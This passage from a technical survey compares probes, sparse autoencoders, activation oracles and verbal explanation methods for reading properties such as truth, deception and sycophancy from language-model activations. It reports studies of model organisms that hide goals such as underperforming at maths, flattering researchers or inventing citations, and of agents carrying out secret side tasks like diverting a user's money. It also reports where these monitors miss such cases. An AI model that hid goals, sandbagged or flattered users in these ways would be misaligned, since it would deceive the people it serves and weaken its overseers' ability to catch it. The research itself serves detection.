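The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that output 0.5 for everything would also make it zero, so the second term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The claim's score is then (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)/2, or 0.85 in the first case.

The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". A probe that gives every true text 1 and every false text 0 has a loss of zero, and so does its exact reverse, so fixing the sign still takes a few labelled claims. A more serious problem is that other properties besides truth belong to exactly one text in each pair. One is ending in "Yes", which CCS removes by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts. The method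 has no similar protection against subtler properties, such as whether the answer agrees with an opinion in the prompt.

Sadiekh and colleagues tested the stability of CCS on 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, either by inserting "not" or by writing an independent sentence on the same topic. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is p⁺q⁺ + p⁻q⁻, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities the probe gives to a statement with "Yes" and with "No", and q⁺ and q⁻ are those for the opposite statement. If p⁺ is 0.85, q⁺ is 0.88, p⁻ is 0.15 and q⁻ is 0.12, the index is 0.77, a strong contradiction.

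The probes separated the pairs more accurately in larger models and gave more stable answers in instruction-tuned ones. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" lowered the scores of the models that had done well, but not of the others. We would expect this if CCS had picked up the meaning of the negation only in the better models. However, the statements express opinions about social groups, so we can conclude little about factual claims from these results.

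Unlabelled directions score lower than labelled probes in these comparisons. In OpenHalDet, a method of this kind scored about 0.07 below the linear probe on Llama-3.2-3B. The gap was much larger in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). *AxBench* used GPT-4o-mini to write texts about 500 concepts, with 144 training texts and about 72 test texts for each. Some of the negative test texts used a related word in a different sense. The table shows the average AUROC over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

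| Method | Labelled examples of the concept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model to judge the text | No | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | Yes | 0.917 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 |
| Linear artificial tomography (LAT) | No | 0.712 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | No | 0.695 |
| First principal component | Positives only | 0.652 |

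LAT pairs up training texts at random, takes the difference between the two activations in each pair, scales it to length 1, and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. The procedure doesn't specify the concept of interest, and the largest source of variation is often something else, as it was in Kumar's deception data. Adding a question about the concept to the text helps LAT find it. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tried this with GPT-4o at OpenAI. LAT then matched labelled probes in some tests with few examples, but did no better than reading the model's own yes-or-no answer to the question.

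### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation h as a combination of a few learned features. It computes the strength of feature i as

fᵢ = σ(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

where σ sets small values to zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of one vector per feature. Training minimises the error of the rebuilt activation while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. It needs no labels but a great deal of text. Tillman and Mossing's SAE has about half a million features, of which 64 are active per token, and they trained it on 136 billion tokens and then on another 7.7 billion from chat-style conversations. Afterwards, a language model usually writes a description of each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

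Without σ, the strength of a feature is a weighted sum plus a constant, which is exactly the form of a linear probe. The only difference is that the weights come from reconstructing activations instead of from labels. A linear classifier on several features also reduces to a single linear probe if we leave out σ, since

Σ vᵢ(wᵢ·h + bᵢ) = (Σ vᵢwᵢ)·h + constant

At a single token, an SAE can therefore improve on a linear probe only through its nonlinearity σ or by guiding the fit towards better directions when labels are scarce. Over a whole text, it can also make tokens easier to combine.

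In AxBench, the features scored 0.695 when Wu and colleagues chose them by their descriptions and 0.917 when they used labelled examples. The concepts came from the feature descriptions, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to match it. The descriptions therefore seem to be a large part of the problem, and Wu and colleagues note that the descriptions often refer to particular words and miss more abstract ideas. The linear probe's lead over the features chosen by description grew when concepts were rare. When the share of positive texts was lowered from half to about 1 percent at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the probe's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.68, and that of the features fell from 0.77 to 0.28.

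*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, October 2026) shows how much information a few well-chosen SAE features can retain from the full activation. The study used 26 fact patterns that matter in trade-secret disputes, such as whether the plaintiff took security measures. Language models wrote and labelled short passages about them, and a human check of 220 passages confirmed 98.6 percent of the labels. Zhang and Ashley then fitted classifiers to the full activation and to the selected features in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The features below come from each model's middle sampled layer.

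| Input to the classifier | Average AUROC, by model |
|---|---|
| Five random features | 0.53–0.58 |
| The best single feature | 0.94–0.95 |
| The best five features | 0.986–0.988 |

With the full activation, the best layer for each factor scored between 0.998 and 1.000. Zhang and Ashley chose that layer on the test set, but scores this high leave little room for bias. A classifier using only words and word pairs was also nearly perfect, so the passages are too easy to show whether the features represent legal ideas or typical vocabulary. The choice of features was fairly stable in Qwen3-8B. When Zhang and Ashley resampled the training passages, the selected sets of five features overlapped enough to meet their threshold for 22 of the 26 factors.

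Tillman and Mossing tested SAEs on harder data: expert-labelled harassment and violence, the correctness of GPT-4o's answers to difficult factual questions, and sentiment in film reviews. They took each feature's maximum activation over all tokens, kept the 1,000 features that differed most between the classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. With enough training data, this method beat an ordinary last-token probe on most tasks. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate over all tokens made the ordinary probe worse, which makes sense because individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning.

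The SAE probes' advantage was less reliable on new kinds of text. Tillman and Mossing tested how well probes transferred from English to other languages and from one conversation format to another. For a given score on familiar text, the SAE probes transferred worse than the last-token probe in two of four cases. Prompted probing, an alternative that takes fewer resources, adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and fits an ordinary linear probe to the last activation. It needed the fewest labelled examples and transferred at least as well as the last-token probe in all four cases, but it requires another forward pass. Combining the two methods helped little more.

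The factual questions in this study have a weakness as a test of hallucination detection. Tillman and Mossing kept only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly all five times or incorrectly all five times. All the answers to a question therefore have the same label, so any of these classifiers could succeed by recognising hard questions.

### Probes with more capacity

The simplest nonlinear probe is a small neural network, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP. It computes

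s = w₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The version in *Telling FIBS* has 256 hidden units, so for activations with 4,096 coordinates it has about a million weights per layer, while a linear probe has 4,097.

A higher score from such a network doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents the property in a nonlinear way. Suppose an early layer has one coordinate a that is +1 when the city belongs to the country named and −1 otherwise, and another coordinate p that is +1 for plain claims and −1 for claims with "not". A claim is true exactly when a × p = 1. True claims then lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. An MLP can score 1 by computing

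a × p = (|a + p| − |a − p|)/2

with only four hidden units, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). But here the probe has worked out the truth value from two other facts, and the model may not have done so at that layer. The model may also represent a property in several directions, for example one for each kind of lie, which a nonlinear probe can combine.

When a nonlinear probe does no better than a linear one, as in Aiersilan's comparison, the simplest explanation is that the information is available linearly. The nonlinear probe may instead have had too few examples to use its extra capacity. Comparing the probes at several training-set sizes makes it easier to tell these explanations apart.

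Many larger probes also take in more activations. An attention probe, for example, learns a vector q that decides how much each token counts:

s = Σ αₜ(w·hₜ), where αₜ = exp(q·hₜ)/Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

Attention lets a probe find the relevant tokens in each text instead of using a fixed rule such as the mean or the maximum. The axial probe in *Telling FIBS* applies attention across tokens and then across six layers. The study's EFC probe uses the average activation over the tokens and the way activations vary together. The linear and MLP probes read only one token and average the scores from the same six layers.

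The four kinds of probe scored within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models at detecting an agent's secret side task, such as sending a user's money to an outside account. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89, the MLPs 0.94, and the axial and EFC probes 0.98. The MLPs used the same activations as the linear probes, so nonlinearity accounts for about 0.05 of the gain. The axial and EFC probes gained the other 0.04 with more tokens and a different architecture, and the study doesn't separate the effects of those two changes.

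Performance at a fixed threshold differed more. The FIBS researchers set thresholds using honest transcripts held out from the training data, then tested the probes on Kimi K3's answers to politically sensitive questions. The axial and EFC probes caught every deceptive answer, the MLPs caught 43 percent, and the linear probes caught 17 percent. None of the four flagged an honest answer. The linear probes' threshold was evidently far too strict for this new kind of text.

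In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) used a probe that applies attention across all layers at the last token of an answer. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, its AUROC, averaged over three question-answering datasets, was 0.001 to 0.025 higher than a linear probe's. A small neural network's AUROC ranged from 0.005 below the linear probe's to 0.010 above it. Both baselines read only the final layer, which is often not the best one, so some of the gain may come from access to other layers. Suresh and colleagues report that their probe also beat probes at other layers when the questions came from a different domain.

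Prompt-embedding probes change the activations as well as the classifier. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) inserts a few trainable vectors among the embeddings of the question and answer. These vectors work like extra words in a prompt, except that training sets their values directly. The model's weights stay frozen, and a linear probe reads the resulting activation. On trivia, maths and medical questions, the method beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of dataset and Qwen3 model, with AUROC gains of 0.027 to 0.113. The largest gain was for Qwen3-32B on trivia, from 0.755 to 0.868.

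Training through the whole model takes much more computation than fitting a probe to stored activations. On one graphics processor, it took about 85 minutes for Qwen3-8B on trivia and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on maths. The linear probes may also have performed below their best, because Mrykhin and Malykh fixed the penalty constant C at 1. Tillman and Mossing found that a much stronger penalty (C = 0.001) worked best on raw GPT-4o activations, although the right value depends on how the activations are scaled. Neither method transferred well. After training on two of the datasets with Gemma 3 12B, the prompt-embedding probe scored 0.52 to 0.63 on the third, and the linear probe scored 0.51 to 0.57.

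Mrykhin and Malykh also applied their detectors to trivia answers written by other models. The largest detector, built on Qwen3-32B, was usually the best regardless of which model wrote the answers, even when that model was smaller. It must rely largely on the text, since it has no access to the internal state of the model that wrote the answer.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in words about activations inserted into it. Researchers run the target model on a text, save its activations, and put them in place of the activations at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt. The prompt also contains a question, which the oracle answers without access to the text. The training questions have answers that researchers know from the original text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained small LoRA adapters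 on about a million examples, which took 10 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

An oracle's AUROC can be much higher than the accuracy of its literal answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, one of them had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83 when the researchers ranked examples by the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No". Performance also depends on the layer the activations come from. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B completed 6 percent of its tasks correctly with activations from halfway through the model and 41 percent with activations from three-quarters of the way through.

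The most direct comparison with probes is in the appendix of *Telling FIBS* and uses the eight model organisms that deny a hidden goal. The oracle received activations from the denial and from the follow-up question "Did you respond truthfully?", with the answer "Yes" already filled in. The researchers then asked it whether the assistant had been truthful. The last column of the table is based on the organism's own probabilities for admitting or denying the lie. All figures are AUROCs.

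| Hidden behaviour | Oracle | Axial probe | Linear probes | Organism's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Flatters apparent Anthropic researchers' ideas | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
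| Promotes itself in comparisons | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Steers answers towards animal welfare | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The oracle scored 0.15 to 0.19 higher than the axial probe on the first three organisms and 0.06 lower on the fourth. On the other four, the differences were within the margin of error.

The FIBS researchers say the comparison is unequal. The oracle received activations from all 64 layers at every position, while the axial probe used six layers and only the last exchange. The oracle is also a full language model and can compute far more from its input than a probe can. But its training put it at a disadvantage, because it used activations from the base model, whereas the researchers trained a separate probe for each organism. We therefore can't tell from the oracle's lead whether describing activations in words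 is a better method, or whether a probe with the same input would have matched the oracle.

The oracle's lead on the two gender organisms may also have a simpler explanation. The organisms' own answers scored 0.97 and 0.96, so their activations at the follow-up question probably already encoded a strong tendency to admit the lie, and the oracle would only have needed to detect it. On the maths organism, the oracle did beat the organism's own answer by 0.08, but at a false-positive rate of 2 percent it caught only 6 percent of that organism's lies. At the same false-positive rate, its median detection rate over all eight organisms was 43 percent, against 40 percent for the axial probe.

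### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) avoids this requirement by training two copies of the target model together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into a vector ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so the text has to carry enough information to rebuild the activation.

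Ordinary gradient descent can't pass through the choice of words, so the researchers trained the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, rewarding smaller errors more. They first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text, because otherwise the verbalizer produced nonsense. The reconstructions accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations after this first stage, and 60 to 80 percent after full training.

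The loss rewards text for being useful, whether or not it is true. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for instance, an explanation may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations usually get the theme right even when details are false, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it appears in the explanations for several neighbouring tokens.

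Explaining activations is also slow. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released verbalizers write about 130 tokens for each activation, so a full audit of a 1,000-token transcript means generating about 130,000 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues instead explained only tokens chosen by their place in the conversation format. On three of four datasets, explaining 5 percent of the tokens this way kept about 96 percent of the success rate, which is the chance of getting at least one explanation about the threat under audit. This rate doesn't measure how well explanations rank lies above honest answers, so it isn't comparable with a probe's AUROC.

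Torrielli and colleagues tested a common objection to verbal methods, that they may simply reconstruct the text near the activation. They gave the same prompts to models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, including models whose secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow". At tokens where the text was identical, the explanations named the model's own secret word 12 to 25 percent of the time and another model's word at most 2.8 percent of the time. The explanations must therefore have reflected something in the activations beyond the wording. The verbalizers had received no further training on these models.

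### What these methods offer that a probe can't

The methods differ greatly in what they need.

| Method | Labels for the property | Other training | Extra work per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | A few, to fix the sign | None | Two runs per claim |
| SAE features | Some, to choose features reliably | An SAE, on billions of tokens | One matrix multiplication per token |
| MLP or attention probe | Many | None | Small |
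| Prompt-embedding probe | Many | Included in fitting the probe, which takes minutes to hours or more | One more run |
| Activation oracle | None | About a million examples | One run of a second model per question |
| Natural language autoencoder | None | Two copies of the model | About 130 generated tokens per activation |

CCS may be useful for claims whose truth nobody can establish, because it uses a logical constraint instead of labels. An oracle lets a user type a new question without first collecting examples, but both methods still require someone to know what to look for.

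SAEs and natural language autoencoders can also help researchers decide what to look for. An SAE shows which features are active in a text, and overlap between features can be informative. In Qwen3-1.7B, Zhang and Ashley found that the same feature was the best single predictor of two legal factors: that a competitor could have reverse-engineered a product, and that the defendant actually did. A lawyer who saw only two separate probes, each with a nearly perfect AUROC, would have no reason to suspect that the model might confuse the two factors.

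Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a clearer example from their audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The explanations suggested that the model had taken small cues as signs that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the original language. Researchers would probably not have thought to label examples of that belief beforehand. Once an explanation has suggested such a property, they can collect examples and train a linear probe to check for it with one dot product per token.

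## What information the probe recovers

A language model computes its activations only from its input text and its weights. An activation therefore can't contain more information about a label than the text and weights contain together, however high the probe's AUROC.

Someone who knows the subject can label most claims from their words alone. For example, anyone who knows some geography can tell that "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is true. The model stores the geography in its weights and computes a vector from the sentence. If a probe succeeds, a weighted sum of that vector's entries is enough to separate true claims from false ones, so the information has become easy to extract. The sum may still measure something that goes along with truth, such as wording, rather than truth itself.

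A few labels depend on the model's weights as well as the words. In *Telling FIBS*, for example, two model organisms gave the same denial, but only one was lying.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A classifier with enough capacity can learn almost any labelling, so a high score may reflect the classifier more than the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word in a sentence, one of 45 tags, from the internal vectors of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared, so "run" might be a preposition in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels. A probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They then define

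selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it also learns most of the random tags, so the extra accuracy may come from memorising words. The linear probe can memorise words too, since it gets 71 percent of the random tags right.

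Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both the linguistic task and the control task.

Researchers who probe for truth often use a simpler control, in which they shuffle the labels and refit the probe. The AUROC on held-out claims is then about 0.5 however flexible the probe is, because the shuffled training labels are unrelated to the test labels. This control can expose a leak between the training and test sets, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity. Hewitt and Liang's control does, because each word keeps its random label when it recurs in the test set. An equivalent for claims about cities would give each country a random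 label and apply it to every claim that mentions the country. A probe that does well on held-out claims under this labelling can recognise countries, which would raise its score on the real dataset if, say, most claims about Australia were false.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* adapts the idea to AUROC. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the study's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate, so the control probe has only position to learn from. The real probes scored higher than the control in all 50 cases, by 0.284 on average for LLaMA 3.1 8B and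 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For generated answers, question difficulty could inflate a probe's score in the same way, so a matching control would shuffle the labels among several answers to the same question.

### The information-theoretic objection

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has merely learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call this a false dichotomy. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the label Y and the activation h:

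I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the activation, and H(Y | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe's expected log loss on new examples is never lower than it, so

I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − expected log loss

With equal numbers of true and false claims, the entropy of the label, H(Y), is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.4 bits per claim shows that the activation carries at least 0.6 bits about the label. A second probe with a loss of 0.2 bits raises the bound to 0.8 bits. A lower loss always gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best probe available, even if it is complex.

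They then apply the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that no computation on a variable can increase its information about something else. For a model with fixed weights and an input text x, this gives

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; x)

If every sentence produces different activations, which is very likely with real-valued vectors, the activations for a whole sentence carry exactly as much information as the sentence. The same is true of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct. The amount of information therefore can't distinguish a model that represents truth from one that doesn't, and Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction.

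The objection correctly rules out the idea that activations contain information about ordinary facts that the text lacks. It doesn't affect other uses of probes, such as building a detector that needs little compute or finding out what a model has worked out by layer 15. These uses depend on how easily the information can be extracted, not on how much there is in total. A probe with unlimited capacity would be useless for finding out what the model has worked out, since the probe could work it out itself.

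*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how easily a probe can recover a property by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe. A property that requires a large probe or many examples to learn takes more bits, even if the final accuracy is high. The paper reports that this measure, unlike selectivity, doesn't depend on careful tuning of the probe's settings.

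Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models always give the same outputs, their final-layer activations differ, under mild conditions, only by an invertible matrix and a shift. Whether a probe can detect a property therefore shouldn't depend on which of the two models it is used on. The only families of probes that have this stability and a limited number of parameters are polynomials up to a fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 also allows products of two weighted sums. On a task about agreement between two tokens, a simple degree-2 probe beat a linear one by 0.168 to 0.200 AUROC across Pythia models of different sizes. The proof covers only the final layer, but it gives a reason to start with linear probes and to try a quadratic one before concluding that a model doesn't represent a property.

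### What the words alone can predict

A text-only baseline tests the simplest alternative explanation, that the probe has picked up on wording. Researchers train a second classifier on the same claims and labels, using only the words as input. A common version fits a logistic regression to TF-IDF scores, which are higher for words that occur often in the claim and rarely in the whole collection.

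In Tayebi Arasteh's study of medical claims, linear probes predicted a four-level grade of evidence, from high to very low, less accurately than TF-IDF did. The probes' median AUROC over 22 models was 0.718, while TF-IDF reached 0.789. In pairs of claims with different grades, the probe's score ranked the better-supported claim first about 8 to 9 percentage points less often than the TF-IDF score did, whether or not the claims had similar wording. The study's weak-evidence detector had an AUROC of 0.69, which a plain text classifier roughly matched. Much of the signal for the evidence grade probably identifies the source of the claim, because nearly all the very-low-grade claims come from one database and most of the high-grade ones come from a catalogue of overturned medical practices. When the probe was trained on two of the three grading systems and tested on the third, the AUROC fell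 to 0.520.

A better-fitted probe might have scored higher on the same activations. Tayebi Arasteh also fitted a classifier to the activations and the TF-IDF grade score together. It could have matched TF-IDF by ignoring the activations, yet it scored 0.056 lower, and none of the 22 models gained from the combination. That looks like overfitting, which would also explain why the best probe (0.757) came from the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, whose activations have the fewest coordinates. The probes' failure to transfer between grading systems is better evidence than their low scores that they had not found a general representation of evidence strength.

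In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026), the words predicted sycophancy nearly as well as the probe did for one model. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth or of one's own stated position. A user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant disagrees, and the user pushes back with a phrase such as "No, that's not true." The probe has to distinguish replies that give in from replies that don't. The table shows AUROCs.

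| Model | What the user pressed | Probe | TF-IDF | Probe trained on the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | A false claim | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 12B | An opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | A false claim | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | An opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

Baez and colleagues infer from the last column that Gemma represents the two kinds of sycophancy in much the same way and that Llama represents them separately. The TF-IDF column suggests another explanation. Gemma's capitulations tend to use stock phrases ("You're right to push back"), and a probe that had learned these phrases would transfer wherever they recur. Testing whether the TF-IDF classifier transfers equally well would help decide between the explanations, but the paper reports its results only on the kind of conversation it was trained on. The wording is bound to be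 informative in any case, because a reply gives in to a user through its words.

Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2025) ran a more direct test in *Linear Probes Rely on Textual Evidence*. They removed the words that give the answer away and report that the probes' AUROC dropped by 10 to 30 points.

A probe's advantage over question-only baselines in predicting whether a generated answer will be correct varies by model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) probed the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and compared the probe with four baselines that used only the question. These ranged from TF-IDF to a set of features that included a person's guess at the difficulty. On 784 questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline. On PopQA, a set of trivia questions about entities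 of varying popularity, the margin was about 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 6 for the larger Qwen3-4B and 25 for Llama 3.2 3B. Kazei compared the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines, which favours the probe slightly but can't explain a margin of 25 points. Llama's developers had trained it to decline questions that it tended to get confidently wrong, and Kazei suggests that this left a clearer internal signal of what it knows. The Qwen and Gemma reports describe no such training, but the comparison covers too few models to confirm the cause.

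Kazei's probe did better at separating refusals from wrong answers, by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its activations must encode the refusal somewhere before the first word. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model can produce an answer without representing whether it is correct.

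What a text-only baseline tests depends on how strong it is. TF-IDF contains no facts about geography, so a probe can easily beat it on claims about cities, which shows only that word counts don't explain the probe's score. A stronger baseline is another language model, which can classify the same claims using facts learned in training. By the data-processing inequality, a good enough text classifier will match any probe whenever the text determines the label, so this baseline tests whether a user needs access to the probed model's activations at all.

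### Recall instead of truth

Even a probe that easily beats a text-only baseline may be detecting something other than truth, such as whether the model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject of the question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two errors. Asked where the little-known Brenda Johnston was born, a model that has learned nothing about her may guess Portland. Asked where Barack Obama was born, a model may answer Chicago because it has learned to associate him with the city from training text that often mentions them together. If probes detect recall, they should catch the first error and miss the second.

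Cheang and colleagues turned facts from Wikidata into 12,293 sentences to complete and sorted the answers of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B in four steps:

1. Label each answer as correct or wrong by comparing it with Wikidata.
2. Run the model again with attention from the subject's tokens blocked, so that later tokens can't use information about, say, Obama.
3. Measure how far the model's output probabilities move, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.
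4. Average this divergence over the correct answers. A wrong answer above the average is an associated hallucination, and any other wrong answer is an unassociated one.

LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Each detector learned to separate correct answers from one kind of hallucination, with 1,000 training examples of each class. The table shows AUROCs.

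| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

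The method in the last row uses only the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views and needs no access to the model. It comes within 0.06 of the best probe on LLaMA's unassociated errors, so much of what the probes detect there is whether the subject is obscure. On associated errors, popularity and answer probability are useless, and the best probe is far too unreliable for a user to depend on. The probe had trained on exactly this kind of error, so poor transfer does not explain the result.

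Some of the similarity between correct answers and associated errors comes from how Cheang and colleagues defined the classes. They counted an error as associated only if it depended on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer does. But they also found that the subject's activations are about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, and smaller for unassociated errors, which the selection doesn't guarantee. The AUROC of 0.69 may also understate how well a probe can do, because the last-token probe used the final layer, which is often not the best one. It is still clearly above chance, so the probe recovers some information about correctness.

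A probe's overall AUROC can be high even when it detects associated errors poorly, because the overall score is an average weighted by how common each kind of error is. Associated errors make up 16 percent of LLaMA's errors, so a probe that achieved both LLaMA scores in the first row would have an overall AUROC of 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93, or 0.89. In practice it would be lower, because training on both kinds of error at once reduced the AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8. Associated errors make up about 29 percent of the errors on the most popular subjects, which people presumably ask about most. Wang's confident mistakes about company finances may also be associated errors.

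### Likelihood, persona and obedience

Models also state falsehoods because a role calls for them. Von Klinski and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B system prompts such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" for 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, for 8,916 answers in total. The researchers kept only questions that the ordinary assistant reliably answered correctly, and counted any answer that contradicts the assistant's belief as a lie. Someone who wanted to detect the character's beliefs would reverse the labels.

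They scored lie detectors on these answers in two ways. In the first, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a detector can succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, both answers follow the character's prompt, so the true answer goes against the model's instructions and is one it would be unlikely to give.

Three further tests each set truth against one other property:

- Likelihood. The model sees 16 rounds of a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. By the next round, it finds the wrong answer more probable than the right one in every pair.
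- Persona belief. The prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the reply free to agree or disagree with her. The wrong answer matches her belief.
- Compliance. The prompt demands an integer in square brackets. The correct answer comes in parentheses, and the wrong one follows the rule. Other items demand parentheses, so a preference for one kind of bracket can't explain the scores.

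The researchers tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. All are linear and differ mainly in their training data, so the table describes each by the data it was trained on. It shows each probe's AUROC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
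| The same, as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful, principal component | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
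| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

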